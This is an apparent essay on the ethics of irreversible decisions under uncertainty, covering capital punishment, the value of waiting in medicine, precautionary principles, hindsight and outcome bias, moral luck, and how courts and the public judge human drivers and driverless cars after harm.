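In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. The distinction is useful because an irreversible change is a reason for caution only if it is also bad enough to matter. In Sunstein's example, losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection.

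Reversing a change is also different from waiting for it to pass. The effects of a cold are temporary, but the patient can't choose when they end. BMJ's *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery* (2019) reserves the term "full-blooded reversibility" for changes whose occurrence and timing we can control. If a patient stops breathing under a sedative that wears off in six hours, the doctor needs an antidote that works immediately.

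### What is different about death

Death is irreversible in all three narrower senses, but so are some injuries. Death differs from them because the wronged person is gone. If a driverless car breaks a cyclist's leg, she can tell investigators that her lights were on, turn down the company's first offer, and accept or refuse its apology. If the car kills her, her family can receive money and a court can clear her of blame, but nobody can forgive the company on her behalf. Investigators also lose her account of the crash, so it may be harder to establish whether the car was at fault.

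Compensation usually moves a loss from one person to another without removing it. If the car destroys a garden wall, a court can make the company, rather than the owner, pay for a new one. If the car kills someone, a court can still make the company pay, but most of the loss stays with the victim. The company can promise to compensate owners fully for property damage, but it can't make that promise to the people it might kill. This seems to be a reason, based on fairness, to take extra care when lives are at risk, and it would apply even if the wall and the life somehow had the same value.

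### Whether execution is more final than prison

Opponents of the death penalty often argue that states should not use a punishment they cannot correct when a similar, correctable one is available. They think a state can correct a wrongful prison sentence but not a wrongful execution. In the US Supreme Court case *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Brennan wrote that "the finality of death precludes relief".

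Davis (1984), in *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*, argues that the contrast between imprisonment and execution is less sharp than it seems. A state can't give a released prisoner the life he would have had outside prison, and after a wrongful execution it can still declare the man innocent and compensate his estate.

Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, strengthens this argument before rejecting it. He starts from Davis's distinction between absolute and substantial revocation. Revoking a punishment absolutely would return the person to exactly the condition he was in before, which no state can do for any serious punishment. Revoking it substantially means doing everything possible to make up for the wrong, or enough that the victim would say it had been worth it. Many prison sentences can be substantially revoked. Yost says he would gladly accept two days of wrongful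 imprisonment for $100,000 and a widely publicised announcement of his innocence.

To show how an execution might also be substantially revocable, Yost imagines a father with an incurable disease who works two factory jobs so that his daughter can afford college. The state executes him for a murder he didn't commit, then discovers its mistake, clears his name and pays his daughter a million dollars. The father might well have chosen this over living out the rest of his life.

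One objection is that he no longer exists when the money arrives, so it cannot benefit him. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg hold that people are harmed when something thwarts their interests, whether or not they ever feel it. If a man's son dies in a plane crash far away, most people would say the crash harms the father at that moment, before he hears of it. On this view, events after a person's death could also harm or benefit the person who was once alive. Walter Glannon replies that a harm has to change someone's body or mind for the worse. Yost thinks each side assumes the account of harm it needs, and he leaves the question open.

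Yost himself argues that compensation is only part of revoking a punishment. If a state paid a wrongly convicted prisoner generously but kept him locked up, nobody would say it had revoked his sentence. It must also give him back control over his life, which it cannot do for a prisoner it has executed. Davis warned against making too much of a freed prisoner's liberty to walk about and fall asleep in a dingy room. Yost replies that this ignores the value of directing one's own life.

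Yost identifies a real difference, but it is narrower than it first appears. A prisoner who dies of a heart attack a month before a laboratory proves his innocence never regains control over his life either. Prison leaves time for a remedy but doesn't guarantee one, and the value of that time depends on how often people discover mistakes before it runs out. Davis reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the main difference between the punishments is how long the state has to find an error and cancel the sentence, and that fallible people should, other things being equal, avoid punishments that make correction less likely.

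New evidence can take decades to appear. In *The Impermissibility of Execution*, Yost (2023) reports that DNA tests have cleared 375 people convicted in the United States since 1989, including 21 who were on death row. DNA fingerprinting did not exist before 1984, so no earlier court could have known which of its verdicts the tests would overturn. Yost infers that some doubt remains in every capital case. Even a court with no particular reason to doubt a verdict can't reliably tell whether later evidence would overturn it.

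Yost concludes that courts should risk punishing too lightly rather than execute anyone. He argues that the same reasoning doesn't require shorter and shorter prison sentences, and eventually none, because a state can make amends for an excessive prison sentence, which makes the risk of imposing one easier to justify.

In *How should we think about the Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Euthanasia?*, Sudarshan objects that the argument from irrevocability against the death penalty applies equally to voluntary euthanasia. A doctor may fail to notice that a patient agreed to die under pressure from relatives, and nobody can compensate the patient afterwards. Anyone who thinks the risk of an irrevocable mistake is a conclusive reason to abolish the death penalty should therefore oppose euthanasia too. Several countries, including Canada and Belgium, have abolished the death penalty and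 legalised euthanasia.

This is a good objection to treating finality as decisive. It is weaker against Davis's version of the argument, because delay does more harm in one practice than in the other. If a convicted murderer stays in prison, the public is protected and the state could still execute him later. A dying patient whose doctor makes her wait may spend that time in severe pain. The possibility of an irrevocable mistake is a reason to wait in both cases, but the reasons against waiting are much stronger in the patient's.

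### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how uncertainty and irreversibility together can favour delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they don't yet know what the forest will be worth but expect to find out, they should reduce their estimate of the benefits of logging to reflect the options it would destroy. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, and economists call this result the irreversibility effect.

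Fisher later stated three conditions for this effect: people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, they expect to learn more as time passes, and at least one option is irreversible. The reversible options then have an additional value, the value of waiting.

A hypothetical operation shows how large this value can be. The operation is worth 10 to the patient if it goes well, and not operating is worth 0. But it kills the 5% of patients who have a hidden condition, and a death counts as −100. A test would show for certain whether the patient has the condition, but it takes time.

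Operating now = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Testing first = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − cost of delay = 9.5 − cost of delay

The surgeon should test first unless the delay would do more than 5 units of harm, which is the 5% chance of the condition multiplied by the 100 units of harm the patient would suffer.

| Chance of the hidden condition | Value of operating now | Best choice without a test | Value with a free, instant test | Highest delay cost worth accepting |
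|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Operate | 9.9 | 1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | Operate | 9.5 | 5 |
| 20% | −12 | Don't operate | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | −45 | Don't operate | 5 | 5 |

The test is worth the most, about 9.1, when the chance of the condition is one in eleven. At that point, operating and not operating are equally good without a test, so the surgeon has the most to gain from learning which is right. When the condition is very rare or very common, the test will probably confirm what she would have done anyway.

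A less accurate test justifies less delay. Suppose the test misses one in five patients with the condition and gives a false alarm for one in ten patients without it. Testing first is then worth 7.55 before subtracting the harm from delay, so the surgeon should wait for the test if that harm is no more than about 3.

Suppose instead that the condition becomes apparent an hour after the operation and the surgeon can then undo most of the damage, leaving the patient 15 worse off rather than dead. Operating now would be worth 8.75, and the test would be worthwhile only if the loss from delay were less than 0.75. The surgeon eventually finds out about the condition in both versions, but the test is worth much more in the original because, without it, the discovery comes too late to help. In this calculation, irreversibility matters only because it makes the final loss larger.

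A surgeon can miss all this if she only compares operating with not operating. Since 4.5 is more than 0, she would operate, and her arithmetic would be correct. A program that compared the same two options would make the same mistake.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the patient is bleeding and may die before the test result arrives. If a death during the delay also counts as −100, and the delay does no other harm, testing first is better only if the chance of such a death is below about 4.6%. Because either choice can now lead to an irreversible harm, irreversibility alone isn't a reason to prefer one, and the surgeon has to compare the probabilities.

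Public decisions also often involve irreversible losses on both sides. The American judge Richard Posner defended early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as a way of keeping options open, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. But money spent on replacing power stations can't be recovered either, and some economists have used the same reasoning to argue for smaller cuts until more is known. Sunstein compares the irreversible losses on both sides and thinks those from climate change are large enough to justify the spending.

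Waiting is also pointless if the surgeon will learn nothing useful from it, perhaps because she can learn only by acting. Some conditions are visible only after an incision, so she might make a small one and then decide whether to continue. This still keeps her options open, although she acts sooner.

A delay may help one person and harm another. Sunstein makes this point about environmental precautions, whose cost may fall mostly on people who can least afford it. In a crowded emergency department, a twenty-minute test may protect the patient who has it while the next patient gets worse in the corridor. A triage program that calculated the value of waiting separately for each patient would leave out the harm to the others. Sunstein adds that flexibility is sometimes harmful, which is why Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. He knew he would make a worse choice once he heard the Sirens.

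The prospect of more information may favour a larger irreversible step now. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the irreversibility effect, in which expecting to learn more favours keeping options open, depends on how the earlier choice alters the value of later ones. In some models the effect is reversed.

A doctor who expects to learn more about a patient can sometimes give a larger irreversible dose now, because she can still adjust the later doses. Suppose a drug stays in the body, so a dose cannot be taken back. In each of two weeks, the first unit is worth 3 to the patient, a second unit is worth 2 more, and further units add nothing. One patient in ten is sensitive and will die if the total exceeds two units, while the others can safely take four. If the doctor will never know who is sensitive, she should give one unit each week, for a total value of 6. If a blood test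 will identify the sensitive patients before the second week, she should give two units in the first week, then none to the sensitive patients and two more to the others. The average value is then 9.5, compared with 7.8 if she starts with one unit.

### Precaution and the worst case

In all these examples the doctor knows the probabilities. The precautionary principle is mainly for cases in which the probabilities are unknown, and governments have put versions of it into several environmental agreements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't determine what to do. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers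 and environmentalists drew up a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment.

Precaution in this sense can mean waiting or acting early. For the surgeon it means postponing the operation, but for a government facing climate change it may mean acting before the evidence is complete. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) connect the principle with managing a risk while information about the damage is still arriving.

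The strong version has a serious difficulty, because precautions can be dangerous too. Sunstein's example is that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. A principle that forbids every activity with a possible serious harm may forbid both options.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a more precise form of the precautionary principle in 2014. Any version has to specify how serious the possible harm must be, how much evidence for it is enough, and which precaution to take. He also requires consistency, meaning that the standard that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. Among the precautions that pass this test, decision-makers should choose the one with the smallest drawbacks.

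Suppose a hospital wants to let software set drug doses without a nurse checking them. One version of the principle might be that the hospital should keep the check if there is credible evidence that unchecked doses could kill a patient. This is consistent if the check takes a minute. But if the hospital has so few nurses that patients die waiting for one, the same standard counts against the check, and the hospital needs a different precaution, such as checking only unusual doses.

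In his 2006 version of the precautionary principle, Stephen Gardiner argues that it is reasonable to guard against the worst case when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He took these conditions from John Rawls, who used them to defend the minimax rule, which philosophers often call "maximin". Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody has to plan for every disaster they can imagine.

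The hospital meets these conditions if it has no good estimate of how often the software would make a fatal error, would save only a minute per patient by dropping the check, and can safely keep the check. The night road case doesn't meet them, even when the engineers can only say that the chance a person is there is between 1% and 40%, because either braking or looking again can lead to a death.

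In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi argued against worst-case reasoning with the example of a New Yorker who has a tedious, badly paid job and is offered an excellent one in Chicago. To take it, she must fly there at once, with a very small chance that the plane will crash. Under the minimax rule she should stay in New York, because the worst outcome of going is death. Someone who always followed the rule could hardly cross a street. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to base a choice on an unlikely outcome without considering how unlikely it is.

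Gardiner's version of the principle gives the New Yorker no reason to avoid flying, because its conditions are not met when someone has good statistics on plane crashes and cares a great deal about the better job. This answers the example but not Harsanyi's broader view that a rational person always has some degree of belief to use as a probability, even when the evidence is poor.

The conditions also bring the principle close to expected utility. Suppose dropping the nurse's check gains 1 unit of utility per patient and a fatal overdose loses 1,000. The hospital should then keep the check unless the chance of a fatal overdose is below about one in a thousand. If it can't rule out a risk that high, it will usually reach the same decision by either method. The methods disagree when someone guesses, on little evidence, that the chance is one in 5,000. A hospital that maximised expected utility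 on that guess would drop the check. Under Gardiner's version of the principle, it shouldn't rely on the guess when a patient's life is at stake and there is so little to gain.

### What expected utility leaves out

Much of the case for caution about irreversible acts needs no special principle. Testing before an operation and giving something up to keep options open while information arrives both follow from maximising expected utility, once the calculation includes later choices and what people may learn before making them. Jackson's doctor also needs no special rule about irreversible harm to choose the drug that cannot kill over two that might cure or kill.

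Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) separates a principle for irreversible harm, which recommends paying for an option to prevent the harm later, from a principle for catastrophic harm. He supports the second partly by arguing that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Correcting that failure requires better arithmetic but no new moral claim. He also relies on the difference between risk and uncertainty, and this argument may need a moral claim. Refusing to bet someone's life on a poorly supported probability reflects a view about how to treat people when evidence is inadequate, and that view doesn't follow from expected utility alone.

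The duty to be able to make amends is another addition to expected utility. Yost's argument is about what a state owes the people it wrongly punishes, so it would still apply if executing murderers and imprisoning them had equal expected utility. Someone who accepts such a duty could include it in the utilities, but would first need a moral argument for it.

Sunstein also describes losses that are irreversible because what is lost has no real substitute. Friendships, children and endangered species are valuable in different ways, and anyone who treats them as equivalent to a sum of money misunderstands them. He stresses that this doesn't make them infinitely valuable, since people take only some of the precautions that could protect their children. A hospital may be right to choose a policy that saves two patients and loses one, but the two survivors don't replace the patient who died, and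 it would be callous to tell that patient's family that the result was a net gain.

These additional claims can lead to mistakes if engineers apply them only to acts. Suppose the bleeding patient has a 6% chance of dying during the test and a 5% chance of having the condition that makes the operation fatal. Operating now is worth 4.5 and testing first about 2.9. If a program counts a death from the operation as −140 because the operation is irreversible, operating now falls to 2.5, so the program recommends the test. About six in every hundred such patients would then die instead of five. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die might defend the extra 40 on that ground, but irreversibility cannot justify it, because a death while waiting for the test is also irreversible.

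## How people are judged after acting on incomplete facts

If a bleeding patient dies during the test or on the operating table, the hospital and perhaps a court will ask whether the surgeon chose badly. By then everyone will know which danger was real, which the surgeon did not know when she had to choose.

### Justified or only excused

A driver comes round a bend and finds three people lying in the road. She can't stop in time, so she steers on to the pavement and kills a man standing there. Someone who justifies her action says it was right, or at least allowed. Someone who excuses her admits it was wrong but denies that she is to blame, perhaps because she was terrified and had one second to choose.

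German criminal law treats these as separate steps. A court first asks whether the act was unlawful, and then whether the person was culpable. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an emergency act if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. On the prevailing view, three lives do not outweigh one, so the driver acted unlawfully. Section 35 excuses people who act unlawfully to save their own life or the life of a relative or someone else close to them. If the three people in the road were her children, a court could find that she killed the man unlawfully but was not culpable. Section 35 doesn't cover saving strangers, though many German scholars accept an unwritten excuse for such extreme conflicts.

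The distinction between justification and excuse affects what other people may do. They may generally use force to stop an unlawful act, even if the person doing it has an excuse, but they may not resist a justified one. An excuse also covers only the person who has it, so the driver's panic wouldn't excuse a passenger who calmly planned the swerve and grabbed the wheel. The German ethics commission reasoned similarly when it hesitated to turn verdicts on drivers into rules for cars.

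Missing facts make it harder to tell a justification from an excuse. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint shoots a driver who didn't slow down, and it turns out the brakes had failed. By the objective ought, which depends on the actual facts, the soldier acted wrongly and needs an excuse. By the prospective ought, which depends on his evidence, he was justified if that evidence was strong enough. German courts do not convict someone of intentional killing if he sincerely but wrongly believed he was under attack. They can still convict him of negligent killing if he should have noticed the mistake. The driver's family may care which defence succeeds, because excusing the soldier means accepting that he wronged the driver.

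### What the decider knew at the time

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Finland into northern Norway. His troops destroyed the houses, bridges and ports of the province of Finnmark and removed most of its people, so that a pursuing Soviet army would find nothing to use. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had expected. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him for the destruction, among other charges, and acquitted him on this charge in 1948. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they considered themselves "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time" (judgment reproduced in United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). Rendulic knew that the Soviets had ships to land troops behind him, and the cold and short days made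 air reconnaissance almost impossible.

Under the same judgment, a general in charge of occupied territory has to demand adequate reports, and if he doesn't, he cannot use his ignorance as a defence. A fair judge therefore has to ask what the decision-maker should have found out, as well as what he knew. A manufacturer that fits cheap cameras to a car is in a similar position to a general who doesn't read his reports.

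Lawyers call the tribunal's approach the Rendulic Rule, and it is well established in the law of war, although Rendulic may not have deserved its protection. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Nobuo Hayashi, Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises research by historians who doubt that Rendulic thought such complete destruction was necessary. Hitler ordered it after a proposal from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, whose aims were largely political. The prosecutors never asked Rendulic why he burned everything when the threat varied so much from place to place, and the judges took his account of his fears at face value. If a machine had made the decision, the judges might have read its estimate of the danger in a log instead of relying on the defendant's word.

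Hayashi argues that an error must be reasonable as well as honest to qualify for the rule. He also considers the opposite case, in which the Soviets did attack. The destruction would have slowed them down, and Rendulic might have looked far-sighted even if he had ordered it for bad reasons. A judge who ignores bad outcomes to be fair must also ignore good ones.

American courts apply a similar standard to the police. The Supreme Court set it out in *Graham v. Connor* (1989, reproduced by FindLaw). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers ignored his friend's explanation, handcuffed Graham and left him with a broken foot and other injuries. The police then learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court didn't decide whether the officers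 had used too much force. It held that the lower courts must judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight" and without regard to the officers' motives. The racist soldier who shoots only legitimate targets would pass this standard, because it assesses his performance rather than his moral competence.

An officer doesn't have to choose the best option. According to FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a page of training material for US federal officers, the choice only has to be within the range of reasonableness, even if hindsight shows that another option was better.

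### Two seconds or the whole stop

A court that judges a shooting from the officer's point of view still has to decide how much of the encounter to consider. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes in 2016 over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move off, Felix jumped on to its doorsill and, unable to see inside, fired two shots that killed him. Two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled in his favour.

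The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). It held that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can show whether a reasonable officer would have seen a later movement as a threat. Those events can help either side. In an earlier case, the Court had approved the shooting of a driver whose car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led police on a five-minute chase at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 mph.

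The justices did not decide whether creating the danger himself, for example by jumping onto the car, counts against an officer. Investigators face the same question about driverless cars, such as the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three others, agreed with the result but warned against assuming that Felix had a safe choice. If Felix let Barnes go, a dangerous man might escape. A chase could kill bystanders, as reportedly happened more than 500 times between 2017 and 2022. Shooting at the tyres could make the car crash. His warning is fair, but it would be more persuasive if he had compared how likely each of these harms was when a man drives away from a stop for unpaid tolls.

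### Why it is hard to forget the outcome

These rules require judges to set aside something they know. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people can do this. A medical journal reprinted his paper in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one experiment, 100 students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 didn't learn how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had happened, so most of these students had false information.

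| Outcome | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students thought whichever ending they read had been more likely all along, an effect called hindsight bias. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In another, people who knew the ending overestimated what others who didn't know it had predicted. A court judging an officer or a surgeon has to make a similar estimate.

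Attempts to repeat the hindsight bias experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues replicated one of the experiments in 2021 with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), but the entry records the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Hundreds of other studies have found the bias in medicine, politics and law, so the failures give more reason to doubt its size in a particular setting than to doubt that it exists.

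Whether people can correct for hindsight bias is less certain. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people couldn't avoid the bias even after psychologists briefed them on it and encouraged them to try. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports that people gave lower estimates of an event's probability when, after first estimating it in hindsight, they were told to estimate it again from the standpoint of foresight. Their average fell from about 59% to 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Asking for both estimates may work better than a general warning, though a judge who has spent weeks hearing about a death has more to put aside than a volunteer reading about a stranger's problem.

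In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought it should. Others, given the same background information, acted as jurors after a flood, and more than half found the city negligent for not having paid for the precaution. Warning jurors about hindsight made little difference.

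People also judge decisions by their results when they are given the probabilities. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five studies in 1988 and called it outcome bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. On these figures, the operation adds 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 years on average. Participants read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, and they rated the decision as better when he lived. Both versions gave the 8% risk, so misremembering it can't explain the difference. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first study in 2023 with nearly 700 people online and found the bias again, even among those who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

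Investigators could use a driverless car's recordings to reduce both biases. They could cut the recordings off at the moment the car acted and mix them with recordings from similar situations in which nobody was hurt. Reviewers who didn't know which recording ended in a death would have to judge the decisions on their merits. Courts can do this less well with human decisions, because there is no recording of what a person, such as a surgeon, was thinking.

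### Two equally careless drivers

Outcome bias is an error only if the outcome makes no difference to what someone deserves. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel presented a pair of papers called *Moral Luck*. Suppose two drivers both look at their phones for three seconds on the same street. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver much more. But it also seems plain that people are to blame only for what they control, and neither driver controlled where the child was.

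Nagel thought that both convictions are deeply held and did not claim to reconcile them. Giving up the idea that blame depends on control seems unfair, but Nagel feared that applying it consistently would leave hardly anything to blame, because luck also affects which situations people face and what temperament they bring to them. For example, a driver who has never had to choose between killing one person and killing three has been lucky in the situations they faced.

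Some philosophers accept that luck changes how much blame a person deserves. On their view, the most important moral difference between the two drivers is that the first killed a child. The law largely reflects this view. In England and Wales, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment for causing death by dangerous driving and two years for dangerous driving that injures nobody.

Others think the outcome changes only what we know or feel about the driver. Usually we can't see how carefully people drive, so a death is evidence of carelessness. Suppose one driver in ten is careless, and careless drivers are ten times as likely as careful ones to kill someone. Once a driver has killed, the probability that he was careless rises from 10% to about 53%, so it makes sense to think worse of him. But in the example we already know that both drivers looked at their phones for three seconds, so the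 child's death isn't further evidence of how carelessly either of them drove. On this view, people who still blame the first driver more are either treating the death as evidence out of a habit that is useful in other cases, or mistaking their grief for a judgement about him.

Michael Zimmerman, whose account of obligation relies on the agent's evidence, keeps part of both views. The driver who killed someone is to blame for more things, since he is to blame for a death, but his degree of blame is no greater. This seems right about the drivers' characters and choices, but it doesn't explain why their punishments should differ so much. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that the law in effect runs a lottery. Everyone who takes the same risk with other people's lives also takes the same risk of a heavy sentence, and the outcome decides who receives it. Lewis wasn't sure that such a lottery was just,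 but he thought it was less obviously unjust than punishing people for bad luck.

Moral luck matters less for a company with a large fleet. Suppose a flaw in a car's software gives each car a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year. The owner of a single car will almost certainly be lucky. A company with 50,000 such cars should expect about five deaths that year, and has less than a 1% chance of having none. It can fairly blame luck only for who died and when. A regulator that recalls every car with the flaw after one of them kills someone is treating equally dangerous cars alike, whether or not they have caused a death.

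### The driver who did nothing wrong

Williams also considered people who are not careless. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees it regrets it, but the driver feels something that a bystander couldn't, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this "agent-regret". Friends will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about him if he accepted this too easily. He may want to do something for the family, while knowing that nothing he does can make up for the child's death.

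Agent-regret, unlike remorse, doesn't require believing that one did wrong, so it suits decisions made with missing facts. If two patients need the same ventilator, and a doctor gives it to the one with the better test results but both die, she may have nothing to apologise for. She might still lie awake over their deaths, and most people would think better of her for it.

A driverless car doesn't feel agent-regret, and whether that matters depends on what the feeling does. If it mainly makes people more careful, engineers can get the same effect by changing the software. That would be more reliable, because an experienced driver who has killed a child may become too frightened to drive well. Regret can also mislead people, because they can feel it as readily about bad luck as about bad choices. A surgeon who loses a patient to a rare complication may stop offering an operation that saves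 most of those who have it.

The feelings also acknowledge the victim. When the lorry driver visits the family, he shows them that the child's death has changed his life too. A message of regret generated by the car would be an insult, but somebody connected with the car may be able to offer what the family wants. It helps here to separate two kinds of responsibility, as *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) does. Porter imagines Jacinta, whose self-driving car takes a detour past a park. A child runs out from behind parked cars, and striped shadows from the trees make the car slow to detect the child. The car asks Jacinta to take over too late for her to react, and it hits the child.

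Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" in such cases, because no human had enough control over the car or knew what it was about to do. Porter answers that the harm is attributable to the people who delegated the driving to it, including Jacinta, who used it that day, and the people who designed and approved it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the car did not morally justify exposing others to the risk. So the harm can be attributable to someone who is not to blame for it, which is roughly the lorry driver's position. Jacinta may well feel agent-regret, and the engineers could too, although one who wrote a small part of the software five years earlier probably won't feel it as the lorry driver does. Delegation spreads agent-regret across more people, who each feel less of it, and a victim's family may find that nobody feels the death as their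 own doing.

### How people judge machines after a crash

People's expectations of a machine affect how they judge it. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 participants in all. In the first, an automated car had to either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve. Either could end in a collision with another road user, and participants learned the probabilities in only some versions. Their preferences varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but changed much less when they didn't. Many regarded staying in the lane as a reasonable default even when it didn't minimise the expected harm.

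In the second experiment, participants judged the car after it had already hit someone. Knowing about the collision affected their view of swerving more than their view of staying in the lane. This gives manufacturers a troubling incentive. If staying in the lane has a 20% chance of killing someone and swerving has a 10% chance, a company whose cars always stay in their lane would kill twice as many people in such situations, but might face milder criticism after each death. One can defend staying in the lane by default on other grounds. Other road users can predict a car that brakes in its lane, and a company without reliable probabilities can't claim that swerving is safer. But neither defence works when the probabilities are well known and already account for how others will react.

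*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compares reactions to people and machines in dozens of scenarios. In one, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the people for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success, so the expected number of survivors is the same. When the full evacuation failed and everyone died, participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, whom they credited with good intentions. Across the scenarios, Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, it will be harder to get people to judge machines by what was known at the time, although machines often leave a better record of the information they had.

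People may also hold machines to a higher standard when someone else caused the crash. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 5,000 people on accidents in which another driver was at fault. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of an ordinary car. They paid more attention to the automated car and thought it was more relevant to imagine how that car could have avoided the collision. This is partly reasonable, since a car with sensors on every side may have been able to avoid it, but participants had no evidence that the car they were judging could have done so.

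People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. When Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars in which a human and a computer shared control and both made a mistake that led to a death, participants blamed the human more. A company can therefore attract less blame by keeping a person in the driving seat, even if that person has little chance of intervening in time. All these studies used short invented cases, and people might judge differently on a jury, in front of the victim's family.

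### What people gain from judging afterwards

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death, but they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The outcome is broadly consistent with the studies of shared control. The case also shows why people want somebody to judge. Blame marks a death as something that shouldn't have happened, and the prospect of it gives other operators a reason to watch the road.

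Judging people afterward also allows mercy. A court can consider one person's circumstances, such as a job watching a car that usually drove itself, and decide that she deserves less than the maximum sentence. Rules written beforehand can leave room for such leniency but can't specify exactly who will deserve it. Nobody can be merciful to software, because punishment is no hardship for it, but its engineers may deserve mercy if they took care and missed something anyone might have missed.

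Judging decisions afterwards also teaches people, including those who didn't make the mistake. Few officers could have said before 2025 how much of a traffic stop a court would examine, and few surgeons can define reasonable care without thinking of cases where someone failed to take it. But people can also learn the wrong lesson. If a hospital punishes every doctor whose patient dies and praises every doctor whose patient survives, its staff will learn to avoid dangerous operations even when the alternative is worse.

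## Whether life-and-death choices can be fixed in advance by rule

Makers of driverless cars can use a court's verdict on one driver only if they can turn it into a general instruction. In rule 8 of its 2017 report, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving doubted that anyone can do this for genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another.

### The argument of rule 8

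The commission's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The right choice in a genuine dilemma depends on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it.
2. Courts judge a driver who kills someone in a dilemma afterwards, and take her special circumstances into account. If she kills one person to save several, she acts unlawfully but may not be culpable.
3. Nobody can readily turn such judgements into general rules made beforehand, or into programs.
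4. So no program can replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver who is able to judge correctly.

Dilemmas depend on the situation, but a program can take the situation as its input. On the night road, the car's threshold for braking can rise when another car is following closely. To rule out programs, the commission needs the stronger claim that some important features are ones engineers can't list or sensors can't detect. It gives examples when it discusses the rule that a car should damage property rather than injure people. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and another collision might cut off a city's electricity. The commission admitted that no general rule fits every such case, but adopted this one because it is technically feasible and should prevent the most harm in most cases. The same reasoning could support an imperfect rule for dilemmas.

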